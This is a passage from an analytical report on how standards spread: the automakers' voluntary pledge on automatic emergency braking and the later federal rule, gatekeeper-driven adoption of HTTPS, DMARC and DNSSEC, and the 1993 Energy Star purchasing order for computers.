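| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
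| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |

Stellantis did not have to report again after 2022, so IIHS carried its 96% over to 2023. The count of companies that met the pledge includes any that had ever reached the 95% target. Honda reached it in 2021 but then slipped to 93% because of supply problems, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). As a result, 15 companies counted as having met the pledge in the 2022 figures, although only 14 were at or above the target.

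Jaguar Land Rover's zeros are also misleading. Consumer Reports found that AEB was standard on 92% of the company's 2020 models, but the company had not reported that its systems met the pledge's performance standard. Its rise to 60% in 2021 may be due as much to certification, or to adjustments to existing systems, as to newly installed equipment.

### Why extrapolation would have failed

A forecaster in December 2020 might have assumed that each of the five companies below 50% would gain as many percentage points in the next three years as in the previous three. General Motors had gained 27 points, so its forecast for 2023 would have been 74%. A logistic curve through the same two data points, with a ceiling of 100%, would have been only slightly more accurate.

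| Company | Straight-line forecast for 2023 | Logistic forecast for 2023 | Reported for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 74% | 76% | 98% |
| Mitsubishi | 75% | 93% | 100% |
| Maserati | 66% | 67% | 96% |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | no estimate | 99% |

Both methods predict that all of these companies will miss the target. Waiting until 2022 to make the forecast would have helped only a little. Five companies were still below 95% then, and repeating each one's latest annual gain would have put General Motors at 88%, Porsche at 81%, Jaguar Land Rover at 90% and Maserati at 70%. Only Kia, already at 94%, would have looked certain to succeed.

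This is probably because a carmaker's percentage depends on a few decisions about whole model lines. When a company makes AEB standard on a best-selling car or pickup, its figure can jump by tens of percentage points in a year. The pledge had no milestones, so a company could schedule those changes close to the deadline without hurting its standing. Its early rate of progress was therefore a better guide to its production schedule than to whether it would finish. In Consumer Reports' *Joint IIHS-CR release*, IIHS president David Harkey described the laggards' progress in 2021 as a "final sprint".

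Consumer Reports' count of forthcoming models predicted adoption better than the trend did. In 2018, only 18% of the vehicles Hyundai built had AEB, but it was standard on 62% of Hyundai's 2019 models, and the share of vehicles built with it reached 78% the next year. Mitsubishi's share was 39% in 2020, but AEB was standard on all its 2021 models, and the share rose to 92%. The count was misleading for Maserati, which had no 2019 models with standard AEB but still reported 69% that year, presumably because many buyers got it as an option. Still, like Westerbaan's forecast for post-quantum encryption, the count used decisions suppliers had already made but that didn't yet show up in the coverage data.

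The most accurate forecast would have been that every company would meet the deadline. The right level of confidence in that forecast in 2020 is hard to judge, because it depends on how often companies keep such pledges, and this is only one case.

### The gap among heavier vehicles

The results were much more uneven for vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, a class that includes large pickups and vans. Five signatories made such vehicles for the US market. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan equipped all of theirs, Ford 78%, Stellantis 47% and General Motors 6%.

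General Motors nevertheless met the pledge's final target that year, two years before the production year it applied to. The 2016 announcement had promised AEB on "virtually all" trucks in the heavier class, but the 95% threshold was applied to all of a company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds combined, with no separate target for the heavier ones. A company that made relatively few heavier vehicles could leave AEB off nearly all of them and still pass.

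In December 2026, IIHS announced that the companies had met this final goal too. Stellantis, the last to finish, had put AEB on all its heavier vehicles made in the year to August 2026. IIHS listed Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis, but not Ford or General Motors, as having equipped the whole class. Harkey noted that these vehicles are especially dangerous to other road users, so the average hid a gap where AEB would have been particularly useful.

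### What the pledge had

The pledge had few signatories, a numerical target, a deadline, public scores and a credible regulator behind it. The twenty signatories made up almost the entire market, so a company that complied had little reason to fear that a rival outside the agreement would undercut it. The 95% threshold and fixed production year left little room for argument about who had succeeded, and the yearly tables let outsiders name the companies that were behind. In 2019, Consumer Reports accused General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover of letting their customers down, and warned that further delay would show the need for mandatory standards.

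NHTSA could have written such standards, which made the warning more credible. It also encouraged AEB through its star-rating programme for new cars, which listed AEB as a recommended technology from the 2018 model year. NHTSA later observed that only about 70% of vehicles had stability control or rear cameras while those features were part of the programme. This suggests that ratings alone might not have been enough and that the pledge helped get AEB past 95%, though the features differ in cost and appeal.

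We can't tell from one success which of these factors mattered most. The final increases also weren't purely voluntary in spirit, because in November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles. Stellantis went from 43 to 96% in the production year that had begun two months earlier, and General Motors and Porsche made their final jumps after that. The law may have encouraged companies to comply early, since breaking the pledge would only have postponed the expense. But the legal deadline was still years away, so the pledge's own deadline better explains the timing. Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover also made their biggest jumps before the law passed.

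### The advocates who wanted a rule

The consumer groups Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen had petitioned NHTSA for a mandate in January 2016, two months before the full pledge. They wanted every light vehicle to have a collision warning, automatic braking and a system that adds force when the driver brakes too gently. The pledge left out the last of these. The groups argued that the technology was mature, that the agency had already agreed to start work on a similar rule for heavy trucks, and that nobody could enforce a voluntary promise.

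Consumer advocates called the pledge an unlawful "backroom deal" in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Demand Federal Agency Act on Auto Safety Petition* (2016). NHTSA did publish minutes of the negotiations, but the participants came mainly from carmakers, their trade associations, IIHS and the US and Canadian governments. Consumer groups had a separate meeting in late January 2016. The advocates later sued NHTSA for failing to answer their petition. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the agency, expressed their view that "voluntary standards don't work" in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*.

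NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017, saying it had no evidence of a market failure (Federal Register, 2017). It expected the pledge and the ratings together to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of the requested rule, and sooner, because a rule could delay standard AEB by three years or more. It also wanted to spend its time on other rules, including one on communication between vehicles. The agency promised to keep watching the carmakers and said it could begin a rulemaking later if necessary.

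The companies proved Claybrook wrong about how many cars they would equip. The petitioners had a stronger case on performance, and NHTSA eventually accepted much of it.

### The federal rule

NHTSA issued its rule in spring 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the main requirements, which go far beyond the pledge.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
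|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Automatic braking | At the low test speeds | At up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Share of vehicles | 95% of each company's output | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
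| Deadline | 2022–23 production year, later for some vehicles | September 2029, or 2030 for small manufacturers |

NHTSA gave its reasons for the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had AEB because of the pledge, but the pledge only covered speeds up to 25 mph, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at higher speeds. About 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

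Carmakers went beyond the pledge's minimum. By 2022, most of their standard systems earned IIHS's top grade, and many could detect pedestrians. IIHS then dropped the old test from its safety awards because it no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. However, most pedestrian systems still worked poorly in the dark.

The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota and other signatories of the pledge, called the new rule's 62 mph requirement "practically impossible with available technology", according to Reuters' *US rejects bid to rethink new automobile automatic emergency braking rules*. NHTSA made minor corrections in November 2024 but kept the requirement. The group challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office. The court paused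 the case in February so that the new administration could review the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for evidence on whether the core requirements are practicable and how often cars might brake when nothing is there. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final.

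Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure is weak evidence that carmakers don't need more time, because it includes systems that can do much less than the rule requires. The test results suggest that meeting the harder standard is an engineering problem for at least some cars, but they don't show that carmakers couldn't solve it by 2029.

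### How many years the pledge saved

Under the pledge, carmakers reached 95% in 2023, six years before the existing rule's deadline and eight years before the proposed new one. But NHTSA cited the pledge when it declined to start a rulemaking in 2017, so part of that lead comes from the agency's decision not to regulate sooner.

A fairer comparison is with a rule begun in January 2016, when the advocates asked for one. NHTSA wrote in 2017 that research, rulemaking and full implementation often take six to ten years, which would put full implementation between 2022 and 2026. The actual rule allows almost eight years from the 2021 law to the 2029 deadline, and the same interval from January 2016 would end in late 2023. The pledge therefore probably saved between zero and three years, compared with the three years NHTSA originally claimed.

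Those years were still valuable. IIHS estimated that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on its finding that warning and braking systems together halve rear-end crashes. A rule begun in 2016 might also have spent years in court or set a low standard because the technology was less mature. But it would have been enforceable and could have stopped General Motors from leaving AEB off 94% of its heavier vehicles in 2023.

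## Internet security: web encryption, email authentication and DNSSEC

The carmakers' pledge relied on publicity and the threat of regulation, because no signatory could stop a rival from selling cars without AEB. On the internet, a few companies have that kind of power. Google can show a warning before any website that falls short of Chrome's security requirements, and Gmail can reject messages from senders who ignore its rules. These gatekeepers' requirements can act as a private substitute for law.

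Three security standards have depended on gatekeepers, with very different results. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website so that an eavesdropper can't read the page or tamper with it. DMARC makes it harder to send email under somebody else's address. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) describes such impersonation as one of the most common techniques in business email fraud. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, so that a forged answer fails a check instead of sending the user to an attacker's server.

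### Web encryption

To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file in which a certification authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. Site owners usually had to buy their certificates, and they had to install and renew them by hand. Cloudflare began giving free certificates to all its customers' sites in September 2014. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certification authority that opened to the public in December 2015, issues them free to anyone and automates the renewals.

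Google's *Transparency Report* has figures on HTTPS use going back to early 2015, collected from Chrome users who agree to share usage statistics. The table lists these figures alongside the main events.

| Date | Event | Chrome page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Cloudflare's free certificates | |
| Early 2015 | | 30–45%, depending on the platform |
| June 2015 | US government orders federal agencies to use HTTPS on public sites by the end of 2016 | |
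| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | |
| Late 2016 | | Over 50% on desktop, 42% on Android |
| January 2017 | Chrome labels HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" | |
| October 2017 | | 64% on Android, over 75% on Mac and ChromeOS |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels all HTTP pages "Not secure" | |
| About 2020 | | 95–99% |
| October 2025 | | 95% on Windows, 84% on Linux |
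| October 2026 | Chrome asks permission before opening a public site without HTTPS | |

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for 2015, 2020 and 2025. The desktop figure for 2016 comes from Google (2016), and the Android and 2017 figures come from Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before*. Mozilla's Firefox data provides an independent check. The news site Threatpost reported that encrypted traffic in that data reached half of the total about two weeks before Google announced the same milestone for desktop Chrome.

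Measured HTTPS adoption also depends on the unit. In late 2016, desktop users loaded just over half of their pages via HTTPS but spent two-thirds of their time on HTTPS pages. Counting websites would have produced a third figure, since a few large sites receive much of the traffic.

Threatpost and Neowin both credited Let's Encrypt with part of the growth. Its free certificates probably helped small sites most, but small sites account for a small share of page loads. Neowin also reported that 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default in October 2017, up from 37 a year earlier, and companies of that size could always afford a certificate. Technical work and competing priorities were more likely obstacles for them, and Google mentions both in explaining why sites held back. Google itself had trouble with Blogger, its blogging service, because users could bring their own domains, each of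 which needed a certificate.

The federal order can't explain much of the curve either, because it applied only to US agency websites, which are a small part of most people's browsing. It may well have changed those sites, but its timing near the start of the worldwide climb is probably a coincidence.

The "Not secure" labels were the first step in the table to penalise sites for not adopting HTTPS. The label on all HTTP pages arrived in July 2018, too late to have caused the growth up to 2017, although some sites may have moved early because Google had announced it in 2016. On Android, the HTTPS share rose by 22 percentage points in the year to October 2017. If that rate had continued, it would have reached 95% in early 2019. Growth normally slows near a ceiling, so the label may have kept it going, but we can't separate the label's effect from the existing trend.

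Google had also helped reduce the cost before it increased the penalty. It was a leading sponsor of Let's Encrypt in 2017, when Chrome's first labels appeared. That order probably made the penalty more acceptable, because site owners could remove the label for free.

The HTTPS share levelled off at around 95–99% in about 2020. Most of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private sites, such as the settings page of a home router or a company's internal pages. Many routers use the same address, 192.168.0.1, which nobody owns, so no certification authority can verify an owner and issue a certificate. When Thompson and colleagues excluded private sites, the HTTPS share rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. It was over 99% on Android and Mac.

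Some public sites still used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page. These connections ended too quickly for users to see the "Not secure" label, and the companies had little reason to fix them. Thompson and colleagues wrote that for many of these companies the change wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". They expected the problem to last indefinitely if nobody acted.

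Google therefore began to warn Chrome users before any connection without HTTPS. The warning was optional when it was introduced in 2022. In April 2026, Google turned on a version for public sites by default for more than a billion users who had chosen extra protection, and in October it did the same for everyone else. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the old label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data, and that people often overlooked it. Users can still click through the new warning or turn it off.

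Chrome could only do this because most sites had already switched. In an experiment before the change, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. In 2015, when more than half of page loads used HTTP, the same default would have interrupted people constantly, and they would probably have learned to ignore the warnings or changed browsers. The strongest penalty therefore came years after most of the adoption, which makes it a poor explanation for that adoption.

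### Email authentication

DMARC builds on two older standards, SPF and DKIM. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. The owner can then publish a DMARC record, a line of text in the DNS, to ask receivers to check whether a message passed either test for the domain in its "From" address. In the same record, the owner states what receivers should do with messages that fail: nothing ("none"), send them to the spam folder ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

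Publishing a record is therefore different from enforcing it. Most surveys count a domain with a policy of "none" as an adopter, even though its owner hasn't asked receivers to stop forged messages. The policy is still a useful first step because the owner can get reports about who is sending mail in the domain's name. An owner who goes straight to "reject" may block legitimate mail, such as customer invoices from a forgotten billing system.

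Few domain owners voluntarily took even the first step of publishing a DMARC record. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) collects earlier surveys of about a million popular domains, in which DMARC adoption rose from 0.5% in 2014 to about 1% in 2015 and 5.1% in 2018. SPF adoption rose from 36.7% in 2014 to 49.2% in 2018. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found DMARC records on 4.6% of the top million domains in 2017, and on 5.5% of those with mail servers.

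*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) attributed the slow growth in adoption partly to a lack of critical mass. The protocols bring their main benefits only after enough domains use them, so early adopters gain little from their work. The paper suggested that policymakers or major email providers could require sensitive domains, such as those of banks and government agencies, to publish records.

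The US government had just taken that step for its own domains. In October 2017, it issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave civilian federal agencies one year to reach a DMARC policy of "reject". According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national rules on email security, adoption at the agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months and eventually passed 99%.

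A general trend is unlikely to explain this increase, since adoption among the top million domains rose only from 4.6% in 2017 to 5.1% in 2018. The two groups are not well matched, because agencies take orders from a central authority and most website owners don't. But agencies gained 77 percentage points while the top million domains gained half a point, and a difference that large is unlikely to have a cause other than the directive. The 91% figure covers DMARC adoption in general, so the share of agencies that had reached "reject" by then could have been lower.

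In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC or risk having their mail delayed or refused. Google applied the rules to anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. However, a DMARC policy of "none" is enough, so a company can comply fully and still leave criminals free to send mail in its name. The rules should therefore increase the number of companies that publish a DMARC policy much more than the number that enforce one.

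SIDN, the registry for the Dutch .nl domain, has counts from before and after the change. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives the number of .nl names that support all three standards and the number that support STARTTLS and DANE. These last two protect mail as it travels between servers, and the bulk-sender rules for DMARC don't require them.

| 1 January | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | STARTTLS and DANE |
|---|---|---|
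| 2021 | 1.39 million | 0.75 million |
| 2022 | 1.55 million | 0.84 million |
| 2023 | 1.93 million | 1.24 million |
| 2024 | 1.94 million | 1.26 million |
| 2025 | 2.19 million | 1.20 million |
| 2026 | 2.36 million | 1.05 million |

The number of names with all three standards barely changed in 2023, then rose by about 249,000 in the year the rules took effect and 178,000 the year after, going from roughly 31% to 39% of all .nl names. On its own, this is weak evidence that the rules caused the increase, because the number rose even more in 2022, when there was no such rule. SIDN also pays registrars, the companies that sell domain names, to adopt security standards. SIDN's *Registrar Scorecard yields great results* reported that STARTTLS support had jumped to almost 62% of names within six months in 2018, so large increases can occur without pressure from Gmail.

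The second column makes the case somewhat stronger. Both counts jumped in 2022, which suggests a common cause, perhaps the payments or a change at a large hosting company. After January 2024, the count for the standards that Google and Yahoo required rose while the other fell. We would expect this if the rules had an effect, though one large host changing its settings could produce the same pattern.

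A count of domains is also a poor measure of rules aimed at bulk senders. Most domains never send 5,000 messages in a day, and many send none. If a few thousand large senders complied, the share of mail that is authenticated could rise a lot while the share of domains hardly changed. These counts also don't separate policies of "none" from policies of "reject", so they can't show how many forged messages the rules stopped.

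### DNSSEC

DNSSEC requires domain operators to sign their records and resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, to check the signatures. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, put the rate of checking at 36% worldwide in 2025 and the share of securely signed domains at 7%. An article on the industry site CircleID points out that people often quote a percentage in the 30s as DNSSEC adoption, although it measures only checking by resolvers, not signing by domain operators.

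The root zone, the starting point for every lookup, has been signed since 2010, according to Verisign, the company that runs .com. More than 90% of top-level domains, such as .com and .nl, now support DNSSEC. Yet only about 5% of .com names had it in 2024, according to SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled*. Because .com had 166.6 million names in June 2026, according to DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report Q2 2026* (2026), it has a large effect on the world average for DNSSEC adoption.

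#### Why .com stayed low

A resolver trusts a signed domain's key only if the registry above the domain publishes a matching fingerprint. The company that runs the domain's name servers creates the fingerprint, and the registrar passes it to the registry. When the server company and the registrar are different firms, the domain's owner often has to copy the fingerprint from one firm's website to the other's. An error can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures.

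Many registrars made DNSSEC harder to deploy. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) cites an earlier study in which only 11 of the top 20 registrars supported it. Eight of those let customers submit their key's fingerprint on a web page, and the other three relied on insecure email.

Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025) scanned 287.6 million domains for *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* and found that 5.5% had correct DNSSEC. This is lower than APNIC's 7%, possibly because the scan used only partial lists for some country domains, including .nl. Another 1.1% had signatures but no fingerprint at the registry, so resolvers treat them as unsigned.

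Seven of the 20 largest DNS operators in the scan did not offer DNSSEC. Two turned it on by default, and the rest treated it as an advanced or premium feature, which sometimes cost extra.

| Operator | Domains in the scan | Correct DNSSEC | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | 56.4 million | 0.2% | Off |
| Cloudflare | 27.8 million | 2.9% | Off |
| Google Domains (now Squarespace) | 9.9 million | 45.3% | On |
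| OVH | 2.7 million | 43.9% | On |

Google Domains and OVH ran about 4% of the domains in the scan but 36% of those with correct DNSSEC. If 45% of GoDaddy's domains had also had correct DNSSEC, the total would have grown by about 25 million domains and the overall share would have risen from 5.5% to roughly 14%. As with post-quantum encryption, most of the difference in adoption comes from a few suppliers' settings.

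It is less clear why the default reached fewer than half of these two operators' domains. Misell and colleagues think some customers turned DNSSEC off because they saw it as a liability. A scan can't detect that decision, and the default may never have applied to some older domains.

Defaults may also explain the one period of fast growth in .com. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reported that the number of .com names with DNSSEC rose from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023. Google Domains was big enough to have caused much of this increase, but APNIC doesn't break it down by operator, so the connection is only plausible.

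Automation could remove the copying step. Registries in Switzerland, Sweden, Czechia and several other countries already collect new fingerprints directly from the domains' name servers. But the registries for .com and other generic domains need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, and its approval process has slowed adoption. Engineers have now published common guidelines to help ICANN decide.

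The largest services have mostly chosen not to sign their domains. In 2024, google.com, amazon.com, microsoft.com, facebook.com and wikipedia.org all lacked DNSSEC, although their owners had the expertise to deploy it. Signatures make DNS answers larger, which can slow lookups, and a mistake with the keys can take a service offline. APNIC judged that these companies see too little benefit to outweigh the drawbacks and risk.

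#### Where registries paid

*DNSSEC for .nl* (Henneke, 2019), a presentation for the Dutch registry SIDN, describes a bootstrapping problem. Internet providers wouldn't check signatures until many domains had them, and domain owners had no reason to sign if nobody checked. SIDN started with an awareness campaign. It then learned that the Swedish registry had achieved good results by paying registrars, and that the initial investment was the biggest obstacle for Dutch registrars.

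SIDN offered registrars €0.20 a year for each signed name and deducted money for errors. This was only about 5% of the €3.68 it charged them per name in 2012, and it would have given the owner of a single domain little reason to learn about cryptographic keys. But a registrar could sign its whole portfolio at once, and the largest one in Henneke's table had 403,171 signed names, which at €0.20 each came to about €80,000 a year.

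The response was far larger than SIDN had forecast. At the fifth reading on Henneke's chart, there were 1.28 million signed names, where SIDN had expected 457,000. Growth then slowed sharply, and eight readings later the total was 1.5 million, against a forecast of 787,000. SIDN had predicted a gradual climb, but the number jumped and then nearly levelled off, because a few large registrars acted almost together. Three of them had more than a million signed names between them.

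Other things changed besides the payment. The Dutch government put DNSSEC on its list of standards that public bodies must either adopt or give a reason for not adopting, PowerDNS, a widely used DNS program, began to support it, and SIDN gave registrars close technical help. Henneke concluded that an incentive can work very well if the timing and market conditions are right.

Still, the pattern across countries suggests that financial incentives increase adoption. SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security* lists .nl, .se, .cz and .no as domains where more than half of names had DNSSEC in 2022. All four registries paid registrars to adopt it. In .com, .net, .org and .info, which had no comparable incentive, hardly anyone used it. Registries that pay for security are probably more committed to it in other ways too, so the payments can't explain the whole difference.

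A later Dutch case gives clearer evidence on the effect of payments. Security.txt is a small file that tells researchers how to report a vulnerability in a website. Its coverage of .nl sites rose from 1.5% to 2.1% in 2023 and to 2.7% in 2024. SIDN began paying for it in 2025, and by January 2026 coverage was 12.9%. Use of other standards remained broadly stable, so a general improvement in security habits probably does not explain the rise. However, a text file is much easier to add than DNSSEC.

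Payment did not bring DNSSEC to all .nl names. The share with DNSSEC reached 46% in early 2017, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC Inventory, February 2017* (2017), then nearly 60% in 2022, 62% in 2024 and just over 60% in 2025. SIDN had trouble reaching registrars that sell through resellers or don't run their customers' DNS centrally, since these companies can't turn on DNSSEC for all their customers at once.

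In 2023, SIDN planned to scale back the separate DNSSEC payment and instead make a minimum share of signed names a condition for its other incentives. Coverage held up afterwards. This fits with the initial investment being the main cost, but the new condition also gave registrars a reason to keep DNSSEC on.

SIDN's payments had little effect on internet providers, whose resolvers needed to check the DNSSEC signatures. According to Henneke, the providers feared calls from confused customers, often outsourced their infrastructure and were too big for the payments to matter. The two main Dutch providers each watched what the other did. KPN began checking signatures for its customers in 2020, but VodafoneZiggo still hadn't in December 2022.

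Mandates have produced mixed results. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020) studied US bodies that issue emergency warnings. Despite a government mandate, fewer than 10% of their .gov domains had DNSSEC, compared with about 90% in a separate sample of selected government organisations. A likely reason is that the mandate applied to federal agencies, while many alerting authorities belong to states, counties and cities.

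#### How much DNSSEC protects

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain is signed and the resolver checks the signatures, so counting either signed domains or resolvers that check signatures overstates protection. In 2023, APNIC found that just under 3% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed names. About 30% of users had resolvers that checked signatures, so APNIC estimated that DNSSEC protected around 1% of queries.

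TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports more recent data from the same resolver. In September 2026, 10.36% of queries were for signed domains, but only 0.54% had end-to-end protection. The 0.54% may not be a fall from the earlier 1%, because the newer measure appears to also require the user's side to ask for DNSSEC data. By the newer measure, protection rose by 55% in a year, from a very low base.

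The same data show that multiplying averages can be misleading. About 10% of queries requested DNSSEC data and about 10% were for signed domains. If these were independent, around 1% of queries would meet both conditions, nearly twice the share that was actually protected.

### Why the results differed

Price alone explains little about adoption. A DMARC record costs nothing to publish, yet fewer than 5% of popular domains had one in 2017. Free certificates probably helped HTTPS because cost was one of the last obstacles for sites that already wanted it. The Dutch payments suggest that cost matters most when the company that pays it can act for hundreds of thousands of customers.

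The benefit to early adopters better explains why HTTPS had an easier start. Every major browser already supported it, so a site that switched protected its visitors immediately. A domain owner who published a DMARC record or signed a zone benefited only when other companies checked the record or signatures. But this can't explain the difference between .nl and .com, because the protocol and its benefits are the same for both.

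Who suffered visible failures also made a large difference to adoption. Chrome's warnings appear on sites that have not adopted HTTPS. A resolver that checks DNSSEC blocks domains with broken signatures but lets unsigned ones through, so only operators who have adopted it risk a visible failure. Users don't see a benefit either, because browsers don't show whether a name passed the check. DMARC has a similar problem at the "reject" stage, when a mistake can block the domain owner's genuine mail.

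A gatekeeper could in principle reverse that incentive. Google and Cloudflare run the most popular public resolvers, which accounted for about half of all DNSSEC checking in 2023. If they refused unsigned domains today, they would block around 90% of the queries reaching Cloudflare's resolver, and users would switch to another resolver. Chrome faced the same constraint and waited until HTTPS was nearly universal. Gmail avoided it by targeting bulk senders, who badly need to reach Gmail's users and usually have staff who can edit a DNS record. Threats to refuse non-adopters are therefore most credible when few people would lose access, or when the rule applies only to those who can easily comply.

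Where these conditions hold, gatekeepers can move much faster than governments. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December a plan for Chrome to stop trusting certification authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a widely used signature method, from 15 March 2027. Any site whose certificate depends on such a key will need a new certificate, or Chrome users will see a full-page warning. Google had contacted all the affected authorities, which are far fewer than the websites they serve.

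Google is encouraging, but not requiring, website operators to replace their own P-256 keys and adopt post-quantum encryption. The requirement therefore covers only what a small number of organisations can fix. The notice period is still only 102 days, whereas carmakers got more than five years to comply with the federal automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule and could challenge it in court. Website owners have no comparable right to object to a change in Chrome.

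## Energy Star computers: a voluntary label that became a purchasing rule

Large customers can put pressure on suppliers too, as the US government did in 1993 with computers that sleep when idle. Sleep mode is an energy-saving feature, not a safety one, but the case is useful because researchers later walked through offices at night and counted how many machines were actually asleep.

### A label for computers that can sleep

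The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to cut the electricity that idle computers wasted. According to EPA (1992), people left 30 to 40% of the country's personal computers running at night and at weekends. The agency's own staff did the same. In 1993 Brian Johnson, who managed the computer programme, told the trade paper GCN that asking people to switch off their computers had not worked very well (GCN, *Green's salad days*, 2007).

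Laptops already had sleep modes to save their batteries, but desktop computers did not. *Energy Star Computers* (Johnson and Zoi, 1992) reports that manufacturers said the main reason was the lack of a market. One large company had considered adding low-power states to its mainstream models, until its marketing department advised that it wouldn't be worth the effort.

In June 1992, EPA launched the Energy Star label to create a market for energy-efficient computers. The program allowed companies to put the logo on any computer or monitor that could drop to 30 watts or less when idle. The eight companies that signed up at the start, including Apple, Compaq and IBM, together accounted for 35% of US sales of personal computers and workstations.

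Johnson and Zoi explain that EPA chose to test whether a computer could sleep because that ability was easy to define and most companies could add it soon. A cap on total power would have favoured weak computers and done nothing about idle time. A limit on each user's energy consumption would have required data on how people used their machines, and manufacturers had little control over that use. Under the sleep test, however, a computer could earn the label without ever going to sleep in practice.

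### The 1993 order

President Clinton signed Executive Order 12845, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), on 21 April 1993. It gave federal agencies 180 days, until mid-October, to make sure that all the personal computers, monitors and printers they acquired met the Energy Star requirements. Agencies could grant exemptions case by case, for example if qualifying equipment was unavailable or cost significantly more, but had to report them every year.

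The order went further than the label by requiring sellers to ship equipment to federal agencies with the low-power feature already activated. Agencies also had to cover the feature's benefits in their routine computer training.

The government had never bought enough computers to change the market through its purchases alone. In *Potential Energy, Cost, and CO2 Savings from Energy-Efficient Government Purchasing*, Harris and Johnson put the federal share of national sales of lighting and office equipment at 3 to 5%. Their estimate is from a later date and is based largely on the government's floor space, because agencies kept few usable records of what they bought. The government could still have been the world's largest buyer of computer equipment, as the order described it, because the rest of the market was split among many customers.

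### How a small share of sales can change every machine

The usual explanation for the order's influence is that manufacturers prefer to make one product line, because a second version needs its own design work, testing and stock.

Suppose a company sells N computers a year at a profit of m dollars each, and a fraction f of them go to the government. The feature adds c dollars to the cost of a computer, and maintaining a separate federal version costs F dollars a year. If the company can't raise its prices, adding the feature to every computer is the best choice when both of these conditions hold:

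c < m × f

c × (1 − f) × N < F

If the first condition fails, the company would do better to give up its federal sales than to add the feature to every computer. If the second fails, a separate version is cheaper than a common one. The table shows the annual cost of each choice for a hypothetical company that sells a million computers at a profit of $100 each, makes 4% of its sales to the federal government, and would pay a fixed cost of $2 million for a second version.

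| Choice | If the feature costs $1 | If the feature costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to every computer | $1 million | $10 million |
| Make a separate federal version | $2.04 million | $2.4 million |
| Give up federal sales | $4 million | $4 million |

If the feature costs $1, every customer gets it because the government, with 4% of sales, requires it, but at $10 only the government gets it. Whether the feature spreads to other customers therefore depends at least as much on its cost as on the buyer's size.

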